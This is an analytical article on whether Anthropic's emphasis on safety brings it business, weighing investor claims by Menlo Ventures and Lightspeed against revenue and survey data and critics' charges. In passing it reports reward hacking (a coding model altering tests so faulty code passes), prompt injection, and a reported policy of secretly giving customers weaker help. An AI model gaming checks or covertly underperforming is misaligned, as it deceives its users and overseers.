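# Venky Ganesan's case that Anthropic's focus on safety is a business advantage

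## What Venky Ganesan has said and what his firm stands to gain

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and software and carry out office work. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), in a podcast with one of the seven, Daniela Amodei, dates the founding to 2021 and introduces Anthropic as an AI safety company. Safety here means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or the system itself behaves badly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise customers, the companies and public bodies that buy AI for their own work. Several of its backers argue that businesses buy from Anthropic partly because it takes safety seriously.

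Venky Ganesan is a partner at one of those backers, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. H. DuBose Montgomery, an engineer from Bell Labs, founded the firm in 1976. It backed Hotmail, Siri, Roku and Uber long before Anthropic, and it manages more than $8.5 billion. Ganesan works mainly on cybersecurity and AI infrastructure. He led an early investment in the security company Palo Alto Networks and served on its board through its IPO. He now sits on the boards of several younger security firms, including Abnormal AI and BitSight. He has no seat on Anthropic's board, and his colleague Matt Murphy led Menlo's investment in the company.

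### Ganesan's statements and Menlo's

Ganesan's published remarks about Anthropic are few and short. In a post on 10 April 2025 welcoming a new partner to the firm (Menlo Ventures, 2025), he listed Anthropic among the "AI leaders" that Menlo had backed, but he did not explain why customers choose it.

He spoke again in June 2026, when Menlo announced $3 billion of new capital, the most it had ever raised. "Strong portfolios attract strong founders," he said in the press release, which Venture Capital Access Online carried. The firm's own announcement uses the same sentence without his name. The remark is about what Anthropic does for Menlo, since founders want to join a firm that already owns part of a famous company. The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) quotes him on the worry that AI investment had become a bubble. He called that "a natural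 part of any technology cycle" and said Menlo protected itself by limiting the size of its funds and concentrating on the best companies it could find.

No published quotation appears to show Ganesan tying Anthropic's safety work to its sales. He may well have made the argument on television or in meetings, but nobody can fairly attribute it to him. The documents that do make it come from his firm and from other investors.

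*Tripling Down on Anthropic* is Menlo Ventures' clearest statement of the case. The firm posted it on 3 March 2025, when it joined Anthropic's $3.5 billion funding round. In the post, Murphy describes Claude models as "designed for reliability, steerability, and alignment", so that businesses can trust them and use them in their work. Reliability is how consistently a system does its task without errors or surprises, steerability is how easily a user can direct it, and alignment is how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Trust here means a buyer's willingness to depend on a supplier whose product it cannot fully check. Murphy also mentions Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and rewrite its own answers against a written set of principles.

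That is a brief version of the safety argument, and Murphy gives other explanations alongside it. He says developers and Fortune 500 companies keep choosing Anthropic because of its technical leadership. He credits the partnerships with Amazon and Google for distribution, and he puts the team first among the company's "moats", the advantages that rivals find hard to copy.

Menlo's later accounts lean further toward explanations other than safety. Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026) attributes the original investment to the founders' research record, their "technical depth and clarity of purpose", and the room Menlo saw for another independent maker of large models. It does not mention safety. Murphy discussed the same history on the podcast The Peel in October 2026. According to a Chinese write-up, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局*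 (2026), he said that the great strength of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was building remarkable technology and hiring remarkable researchers, many of whom want to work only for someone like themselves. He also said that consumers and businesses ultimately want the best product. If quality is all that matters to them, they would have bought an equally good Claude from a less careful company.

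### Menlo's stake

Menlo first invested in 2023, before Anthropic had revenue or a product on the market. The round valued the company at more than $4 billion, and Murphy recalled that under the usual rules of venture investing, the deal did not fit any of Menlo's funds.

A year later Menlo led the next round, of $750 million, at a valuation of $18.4 billion. It was the largest cheque in the firm's history, and Menlo's existing fund could not cover it, so the firm set up a special-purpose vehicle, which pools investors' money for a single deal. Accounts of the vehicle's size differ. The Next Web reports about $500 million, with another $250 million from Menlo's own fund and people at the firm. VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the vehicle alone at $750 million. Murphy said on the podcast that it was a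 little over $500 million, so the larger figure is probably the size of the whole round.

Raising the money was hard. Anthropic would not let Menlo show its investors any financial forecasts, and Murphy told the podcast that for 30 to 45 days he feared the deal would fail. Shawn Carolan, another Menlo partner, has called the deal a "bet-the-firm moment". Menlo has taken part in every round since and has invested about $1 billion in total.

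The Next Web reported that Menlo's stake had reached about $14 billion by June 2026. Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Reuters report put Menlo's holding at nearly 1.5% of the company, worth over $20 billion at a market value of $1.5 trillion. Two days later, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put the stake at $25 billion, with Anthropic valued at $1.6 trillion. The figures differ partly because there is more than one way to count the shares. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding and $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares it has yet to issue. Menlo invested about $1 billion, so the two November figures are roughly twenty and twenty-five times its money, on paper. With a 1.5% holding, Menlo's stake gains about $1.5 billion for every further $100 billion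 in Anthropic's market value.

Menlo's interest goes beyond its shares in Anthropic. In July 2024 the two companies launched the Anthology Fund, which began at $100 million and has since put about $250 million into more than 60 start-ups, many of which build on Anthropic's technology. Those start-ups also benefit if businesses trust Claude. Menlo's standing with its own investors depends heavily on the success of its Anthropic investment, and The Next Web described its $3 billion raise as funded, in effect, by that bet. Ganesan also has a smaller interest of his own, because he sits on the boards of security firms, which benefit when companies pay extra for systems they can trust.

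### What the interest does and does not imply

All this gives Menlo a reason to say that safety helps Anthropic's business, whether or not it does. Of the several explanations for Anthropic's growth, the idea that customers reward responsibility is the most flattering to the company and its investors. Menlo's word alone is therefore weak evidence, and its published surveys of the AI market call for the same caution.

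Menlo's financial interest does not make the argument false. The firm has watched Anthropic's customers more closely than most outsiders have, and it risked a great deal of money before Anthropic had any revenue. That investment is good evidence that Menlo believed in Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that safety is a business advantage, because an investor who expected Anthropic to win on coding ability and thought the safety work commercially irrelevant would have bought the same shares.

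Owning a stake in Anthropic doesn't determine what an investor thinks, either. In March 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, Mathews interviewed six of its investors for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (2026) and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought that standing firm would help the company on balance, and that it was right even if it didn't. Another investor, who asked not to be named, remembered Dario Amodei's body twisting as he talked about the dangers of AI at a dinner in 2023. This investor believed that large language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. He was speaking three years after the dinner, but his account suggests that people were already making the business argument when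 Anthropic was raising money on very little revenue, and didn't invent it later to explain the revenue.

Investors' public statements are a filtered sample of their views, since those who praise a company's principles may have reasons to say nothing when it is in trouble. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that many of Anthropic's prominent backers kept quiet during the same dispute. One feared making matters worse with the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence.

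### The same argument elsewhere

Another large shareholder, the venture firm Lightspeed, has stated the case most fully. It has invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic and holds over 2% of it. Lightspeed's *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy*, published on 27 October 2025, starts with cybersecurity. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the line down and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and fuel ran short across the south-east. According to Lightspeed, customers of Rubrik, a data company it had invested in, could restore their systems within minutes of attacks like this one because Rubrik had built security into its product from the start, while competitors had to add it later. Rubrik's revenue went on to pass $1 billion.

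Lightspeed expects AI to follow the same pattern. A finance chief will not let an AI system close the books if it might falsify them, and a compliance officer wants an explanation before the system handles regulated data. In the essay's words, "Capabilities get you in the room. Reliability will get you the contract." On this view, safety work speeds up sales, because a large buyer will keep even an impressive system in testing until someone can vouch for it.

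Lightspeed states its case more confidently than its evidence supports. It says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about three months because businesses trust it not to corrupt their code. But it cites no customer who says this, and a tool that was better at programming would also have sold quickly. Lightspeed also says Anthropic could not have won a US government contract worth up to $200 million without reliability guarantees. That work later led to the Pentagon dispute. The Rubrik comparison depends on a disaster that made buyers care, and Lightspeed concedes that AI had not yet had one.

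Lightspeed also uses "safety" to mean research on keeping advanced AI under human control, protection against hackers, and software that does not make mistakes in the accounts. These overlap, but a company could be excellent at one and ordinary at another. A finance chief pays mostly for software that gets the accounts right.

A CNBC film of January 2026 brought the argument to a wider audience. According to Stellar Moments' *How Anthropic Turned Safety into a Business Advantage* (2026), a summary of the film, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's attention to reliability and safety suited it to selling to businesses, and that the founders had also seen a very large market in workplace tasks. Murphy, who spoke for Menlo, recalled Dario Amodei as a technical leader who wrote long memos about safety when most investors cared about speed. Sameer Dholakia of the venture firm Bessemer appears in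 support of the thesis, but the summary credits him with a different point, that enterprise customers leave a supplier less readily than consumers do. This is a good reason to sell to businesses, but it applies whether or not the supplier cares about safety.

Anthropic also makes this case for itself. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Dario Amodei told Fortune, describing "synergies" between safety research and the models companies wanted to buy. In an information sheet for business customers, Anthropic makes more concrete promises of "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". The sheet quotes Kevin Chu, a product manager at the software company GitLab, who said that when GitLab compared models for writing code, Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors" and wrote consistent and accurate code. Chu is at least a buyer,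 though one Anthropic picked, and he too praises safety and accuracy together.

### The case as four premises

None of these people sets the argument out step by step. The reconstruction below draws on Menlo's post, Lightspeed's essay and Anthropic's statements, and Ganesan has not endorsed it in this form. Four things have to be true for Anthropic's emphasis on safety to be a business advantage.

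1. Businesses lose money when AI fails, so they value safety and reliability. The pipeline story and Anthropic's list of fines and downtime both belong here.
2. Anthropic's safety work gives its customers more of both. Here the slide in vocabulary matters, since training that stops a model from helping to build a weapon need not make it any better at bookkeeping.
3. Anthropic's safety claims are credible to outsiders. Buyers cannot inspect most of what goes into a model, and a careful company earns nothing extra if they cannot tell it from one that only talks about care.
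4. The gain exceeds the cost. Safety work takes staff and time, and a company that refuses some uses of its product will lose some sales. Lightspeed makes the boldest claim on this point: if safety really does bring revenue sooner, there is much less cost to set against it.

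## Why business customers might pay for safety

The business case for Anthropic's emphasis on safety depends on the assumptions that companies lose money when AI fails, that they will pay a supplier that prevents those failures, and that Anthropic's safety work helps prevent them. These assumptions are hard to test while investors use "safety", "reliability" and "trust" interchangeably.

### What a bank or a hospital is buying

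A model can be safe, in that it never helps anyone plan an attack however hard the user tries, but a law firm would still be foolish to buy it if it regularly misread contracts. It might mistake a renewal date for an expiry date, or miss that a clause covers only one subsidiary.

A bank would struggle to trust a supplier that lets no outsider see how it tests its models, when it changes them or where customers' documents go, even if its current model is reliable and reads contracts almost perfectly. The bank could infer little about next month's version from last month's accuracy, and its auditors would want documentation.

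A bank that uses AI to read loan agreements is buying reliability and enough trust to defend the purchase. It gets little private benefit from a model's refusal to help build a biological weapon. The refusal protects everyone, including a rival bank that bought a cheaper model, and companies seldom pay extra for a benefit they share with their competitors. The bank has more at stake when it offers a chatbot to the public, because a stranger who gets the chatbot to write abuse or reveal another client's balance causes trouble for the bank itself.

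In a hospital, safety and reliability overlap much more. A model that invents a drug dose has made an ordinary mistake that can kill someone. But research on bioweapons or on AI systems that escape human control does not obviously make a model more likely to get the dose right.

### What a small difference in reliability is worth

In a hypothetical example, a firm processes 1,000,000 documents a year and is choosing between two models. The cheaper model gets 0.20% of them wrong, or 2,000 a year, and the safer one gets 0.15% wrong, or 1,500. Each error costs $400, so the safer model saves the firm $200,000, but it costs $150,000 more to use, leaving a net gain of $50,000.

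A cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests. If the safer model makes 3,000 more of these false refusals, and each one costs $20 of somebody's time, the firm loses $60,000, which turns the $50,000 gain into a $10,000 loss. The firm would break even at 2,500 extra refusals.

The result depends heavily on how much each error costs. At $4,000 an error, the same 500 avoided mistakes save $2 million, and the firm comes out $1.79 million ahead even after the refusals. At $100 an error, they save $50,000, which does not cover the higher price. So the argument that businesses will pay for reliability is much stronger for hospitals and banks than for a company that uses AI to draft marketing emails.

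The firm would also have trouble detecting the difference before buying. Errors are so rare in both models that, by a standard sample-size calculation, its staff would have to check about 110,000 documents from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Most buyers will instead rely on published tests, reputation and what similar companies have bought, so trust is worth money to a supplier even if its product doesn't deserve that trust.

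### Whether safety work makes Claude more reliable

The example rests on the assumption that the safer model is also the more accurate one. Anthropic's executives say the two go together. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn's (2025) profile for Fortune, Kate Jensen, who runs the company's Americas business, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. She thought the question that mattered to them was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

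Some safety research addresses problems that matter to business customers. Anthropic's sales sheet *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI* describes the company's work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without doing the job the measure stands for. For example, a programming model might alter a test so that its faulty code passes, leaving the customer with a defective product. The sheet also mentions prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Defending against it protects a company's records as well as the public. DoorDash, the delivery company, built a customer-service system on Claude in eight weeks, and Anthropic credits the model's resistance to prompt injection and invented answers with helping to halve the development time. This account comes from Anthropic itself and dates from the time of the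 much older Claude 3.5 models.

Other safety work does little for a typical business. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told Kahn that the company keeps some scientific papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's training data. It also runs separate AI models that screen requests and answers for attempts to get round its rules. The screening may stop a stranger from misusing a bank's chatbot, but removing the virus papers will not improve Claude's work for the bank.

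A company that focuses on safety can still produce an unreliable model. Kahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a safety-testing company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. The model told employees to pay into an account that did not exist, and it offered all Anthropic staff a 25% discount even though almost everyone in the building worked for Anthropic. Businesses pay to avoid mistakes like these, though Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model and one small shop is weak evidence.

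The evidence for the second assumption is better on resistance to manipulation than on accuracy. In its sales sheet, Anthropic can cite independent research that found Claude harder to persuade to break its rules than other leading models. The evidence on accuracy consists mostly of claims by Anthropic and by customers it chose to quote.

### What buyers say

Companies do pay a premium for some models. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reported that, in Menlo's 2026 survey, closed models, which only their makers control, cost an average of about $0.70 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Open models, which anyone may download and run, cost $0.13. Open models accounted for 19% of the tokens American companies used but only 4% of their spending. Buyers who pay five times as much evidently want something that the cheaper models lack, though we can't tell from the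 prices alone whether it is trust or ability.

The best evidence that safety might influence which model businesses choose is an older Menlo survey, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024). Among organisations changing models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. Respondents could clearly choose several reasons, and only five points separate the first from the fourth. "Security and safety" also covers everything from keeping hackers out of a database to stopping a model from deceiving its users. In the same passage, Menlo attributed Anthropic's gain in market share partly to companies moving to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

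Menlo has since put more weight on quality. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), which carried Menlo's announcement of a survey of 150 technical leaders, reported that performance decided the choice of supplier. The key findings of Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) do not rank buyers' reasons, but they sum up the market as "money follows capability". Deedy Das, a Menlo partner, said that the strongest models were getting most of the spending and that no company's lead was permanent. Menlo would gain from a finding that customers pay for Anthropic's principles, so its emphasis on capability instead deserves some weight.

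Buyers do hold back when they cannot get assurances. *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), a report by Madrona, another venture firm, uses a survey of enterprise buyers to rank the reasons trials of AI products fail to become purchases. Difficulty connecting the product to existing systems came first, followed by security, privacy and compliance requirements. "Didn't work as promised" came sixth. This supports Lightspeed's account of why trials stall. But a supplier can meet many of the security, privacy and compliance requirements with good data handling and paperwork, without doing any research on dangerous AI.

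Apart from Salesforce, the customers in Kahn's profile mostly talk about performance. Nick Johnston, who leads Salesforce's technology partnerships, said the company's own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support this view.

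The design software company Figma chose Claude for a tool that builds working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive", and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. IBM liked how Claude handled old programming languages such as COBOL, which still runs on many banks' mainframes. The drug company Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, found Claude better at spreadsheets and presentations.

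Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks, says in Anthropic's sales sheet that each provider's policy on trust and security was among the first things his company asked about. He thought Anthropic was ahead, and he also praised the model's performance. Anthropic chose the quotation, but a bank's supplier could plausibly buy this way, first checking that it can trust the provider and then that the model is good.

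### How much business Anthropic has won

Anthropic's revenue is better documented than its customers' reasons for buying. Citing the share prospectus, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was then $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to 30 September, and about 250 of those brought in at least $10 million.

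These customers could leave quickly if they lost confidence in Claude or found something better. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of the revenue came without a long-term commitment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, who presumably did not choose Claude for its safeguards.

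Using a survey, Menlo estimated Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending at 55%, up from its estimate of 40% in late 2025. An API is the connection through which a customer's own software calls a model, so this share excludes subscriptions to finished products such as ChatGPT. The polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers for the survey between 8 and 26 September 2026. Together they controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

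The 55% is an estimate, and THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) gives reasons to treat it with caution. Menlo combined the survey with its own modelling and owns part of Anthropic. Average spending among respondents rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level while the median rose to only 2.2 times, which suggests a small group of heavy spenders accounts for much of the growth. Menlo has also changed which spending it counts. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated 2024 spending at $11.5 billion, including model training, but its 2026 report counts only deployment and puts 2024 spending at $8.5 billion.

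The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at large companies for a report in early 2026 and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their companies' spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo's survey also put a company the firm had backed, Anthropic, in the lead, though it came months later and measured something narrower.

The survey firm Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) is not a venture investor in Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes its data a useful check. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by SaaStr, the share of about 500 respondents who were using Claude and planned to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while the share for OpenAI's models slipped from a peak of 62% to 56%. The data company Yipit, in figures that a16z published beside its own, found that use of both suppliers had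 grown.

| Survey | Sample | What it measured | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | About 400 US decision-makers, plus modelling | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% |
| ETR, March 2026 | About 500 respondents | Using and planning to continue | 48% | 56% |
| a16z, early 2026 | 100 executives at large companies | Using in production | 44% | 78% |
| Yipit, early 2026 | About 1,000 companies | Using the API or applications | About 55% | About 85% |

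VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), based on a broader question, found in September that 68% of enterprises used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production and 41% used OpenAI, but the Google figure includes companies that may only rent its computers. Anthropic's rapid gain is hard to doubt, since investors on both sides and ETR all found it, but whether it leads depends on what is counted.

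### Other explanations for the growth

ETR attributes much of Claude's rise to coding assistants. Menlo estimates that by September 2026 companies were spending $34 billion a year on AI for coding, more than on any other application, and that the AI labs' own coding tools had grown from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Menlo says companies spend money on work like this partly because the results can be verified. This complicates the safety argument, because a buyer who can run the code and see whether it works has less need to trust the supplier than a hospital using AI to work out a drug dose.

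The timing also suggests that the models' ability explains Anthropic's growth better than its focus on safety does. Anthropic has emphasised safety since its founding in 2021, and it earned $41 million in 2023. Its revenue took off much later. Menlo treats the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the turning point, because that model could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since the emphasis on safety barely changed, it cannot by itself explain the sudden jump, although it may have made customers more willing to adopt a good model when one arrived.

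Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly growth slowed to 45%, from 144% the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several new versions of Claude and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra model. He also mentions seasonal demand and a dispute over data retention, so quality was probably not the only cause. But customers who had chosen Anthropic mainly for safety would have had less reason to limit their spending because of a few disappointing models.

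Anthropic also has unusually good distribution. Nolan reports that nearly half of its revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2025 and built Claude into its cloud service, where many companies already kept their data. Kahn names Figma as one customer whose relationship with Claude benefited.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. This explanation is partly connected to safety. Dario Amodei told Kahn that selling to businesses avoids the pressure to make products addictive, which he associates with companies that depend on advertising. The founders' caution may have helped keep them in the business market, which is more profitable.

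Anthropic's focus on safety may also have helped it build better models. According to Kahn, the company's mission made it easier to keep researchers when Meta was reportedly offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. If those researchers made Claude good at coding, safety contributed to sales even among customers who never thought about it. This is a more convincing account of how safety leads to revenue than the one Menlo and Lightspeed give, but it relies on Anthropic keeping its researchers, and would weaken if they stopped believing in the mission.

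Matt Murphy's stated reasons for backing Anthropic, starting with the team, fit these explanations better than they fit the idea that customers pay for safety, although he also praised Claude's reliability. The published topics for his July 2026 interview, 20VC's *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round* (2026), include profit margins, open-source competition and whether AI companies need their own chips, but not safety. The list may not cover everything he said.

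None of this evidence isolates safety as the cause of Anthropic's sales. To do that, a researcher would need to see buyers choose between two models with the same accuracy, price and cloud availability, made by companies with different safety records. Buyers have never had that choice, because each new Claude has differed from its competitors in all these ways at once. The Salesforce account comes closest, since customers in finance and health care asked for Claude because they thought it was more secure. But by "secure" they could equally have meant that it protected their own data or that it protected the public.

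## Whether the safety emphasis is more than marketing

The Salesforce customers who thought Claude was more secure could not inspect the model, so they probably relied a good deal on Anthropic's reputation. Some critics say Anthropic doesn't mean what it says about the dangers of AI. Others think it is sincere but that its beliefs conveniently favour its business. Still others say it is using fear of AI to win regulation that would keep competitors out. Anthropic could be sincere and still lobby for rules that hurt its rivals, so each charge needs its own evidence.

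### What a pretender would avoid

A costly signal is an action that shows a commitment is real because it would be too expensive for someone who was pretending. Suppose that a reputation for care would bring a company $300 million in extra business, and that delaying a model for safety reasons would cost it $500 million. A company interested only in profit would not delay, but one whose leaders would pay up to $400 million for the added safety would, because the delay is worth $700 million to them. Outsiders who see the delay can therefore infer that the company values safety beyond the business it brings. If the delay cost only $200 million, both companies would do it, so outsiders could not use it to distinguish between them.

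An action shows that the company's concern for safety is sincere only if it costs more than the commercial value of the reputation it earns. The cost must also be less than that value plus the amount the company would pay for safety itself.

The more business safety work brings in, the larger B becomes, and the fewer of Anthropic's safety measures a company that only pretended to care about safety would avoid. This makes it hard for investors such as Lightspeed to argue both that safety work pays for itself and that it proves Anthropic's good character.

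Some actions are also informative because they do more harm to a company faking its concern for safety than to an honest one. An example is letting an inspector read the company's internal files.

A bank can benefit from a safeguard whatever the supplier's motives. Those motives matter to the bank mainly when it cannot check the supplier's work or has to guess what the supplier will do once a safeguard becomes expensive.

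### The charge of insincerity

Critics who doubt Anthropic's sincerity disagree about how it distorts the truth. Cynics say it exaggerates the danger of its models to make them sound powerful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it called too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later, it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has some sympathy for the cynics. But in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026), he also accepts that Mythos may really have been better at finding security flaws and that the cautious release may have been justified.

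In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) complains that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI. He calls its public communications "slimy". In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Soares also argues that anyone who builds such a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely must do everything possible to change that situation, and that Anthropic has not done so.

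A company that used fear to sell its products would probably have welcomed Cooper's question, so the interview counts against the cynics' theory. But it does support the suspicion that Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience.

There is good evidence that Amodei himself believes AI is dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, describes a meeting at which a director proposed a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused, saying that the stakes this time were closer to human survival. One investor called him more a religious leader than a chief executive. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of tombstones, but this is weaker evidence because the advertisement was itself marketing.

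The same report has a more telling example from Amodei's time at OpenAI, when he had no safety brand to promote. Before the company trained GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach human-level general intelligence, and their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

Amodei has also made some costly decisions at Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) gives more weight to November 2023, when OpenAI's board offered to make Amodei chief executive or to merge the two companies, and he declined both. Dubach calls this the most expensive credibility signal Amodei could have sent. But Amodei already ran his own company, and an ambitious man with no interest in safety might also have preferred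 to keep it. The delay is better evidence, because Anthropic gave up months of sales when it had no other product.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Amodei made his own case to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business, including strict filters on biology, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited a contribution of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions, which would make them weak evidence of its values.

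Many of Anthropic's former allies are disappointed with it, though mostly not because they doubt its sincerity. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build ever more powerful AI. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision.

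Anthropic could believe all of that and still be doing what Adler fears. Researchers may choose an employer based on whether its safety emphasis is more than marketing, though few banks will choose a supplier that way, so losing the respect of safety researchers could eventually hurt Anthropic's products.

### Beliefs that suit the business

Thompson thinks that Anthropic really believes it is the only company that takes superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief lets it pursue its commercial interests with a clear conscience. He points to two policies that came with Fable.

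Anthropic began keeping users' data for 30 days, saying this was necessary to stop people from getting around the model's safeguards. Thompson notes that data about how people work is also valuable for training models, and he can imagine safety becoming the reason to train on it too.

Anthropic also said it would make Fable less effective at helping to develop the most advanced language models, without telling the user when it did so. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but those developers are also its competitors. It soon backed down, and now passes such requests from Fable to an older model and tells the user.

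The hidden version of this policy hurt the business case more than any doubt about motives did. Anthropic's selling point is trust, and it had announced that it would sometimes secretly give customers deliberately worse work. Few companies build frontier models, but any customer could reasonably wonder what else Anthropic might degrade.

Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, "and often they were". He thinks this approach is very effective for Anthropic, since its researchers get a mission and the company gets policies that help it make money. It also frightens him, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

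Amodei does not deny that safety and self-interest overlap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces push other companies to adopt them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this.

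He also told Calvin that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any of Anthropic's decisions. That is fair, and it shows a weakness in Thompson's argument. If every policy that helps the business counts as evidence of convenient belief, then policies that hurt the business, such as delaying the first Claude and refusing the Pentagon's terms, should count as evidence against that.

Anthropic's claims about safety can help its business and still be true. But the company would call itself careful whether or not it was, so its statements are weak evidence either way. A buyer has to look at what outsiders have checked.

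### Rules that could shut out rivals

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and founder of the investment firm 8VC, has made the third charge most bluntly. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* reports that at a Reuters event in September 2026, he called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of an oligopoly controlling government policy. He particularly objected that people close to the two companies were funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale owns shares in Anthropic and said he was proud to, so he was arguing against part of his own interest, although he also invests in many other technology companies.

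Regulation can protect large companies. If audits and risk reports cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of what it earned in the first nine months of 2026, while a developer with $100 million in revenue would spend 20% of it. Companies that give away open models have another reason to worry, because warnings about the dangers of those models also help Claude, which competes with them.

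The best document for testing whether Anthropic's safety emphasis is more than marketing is a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

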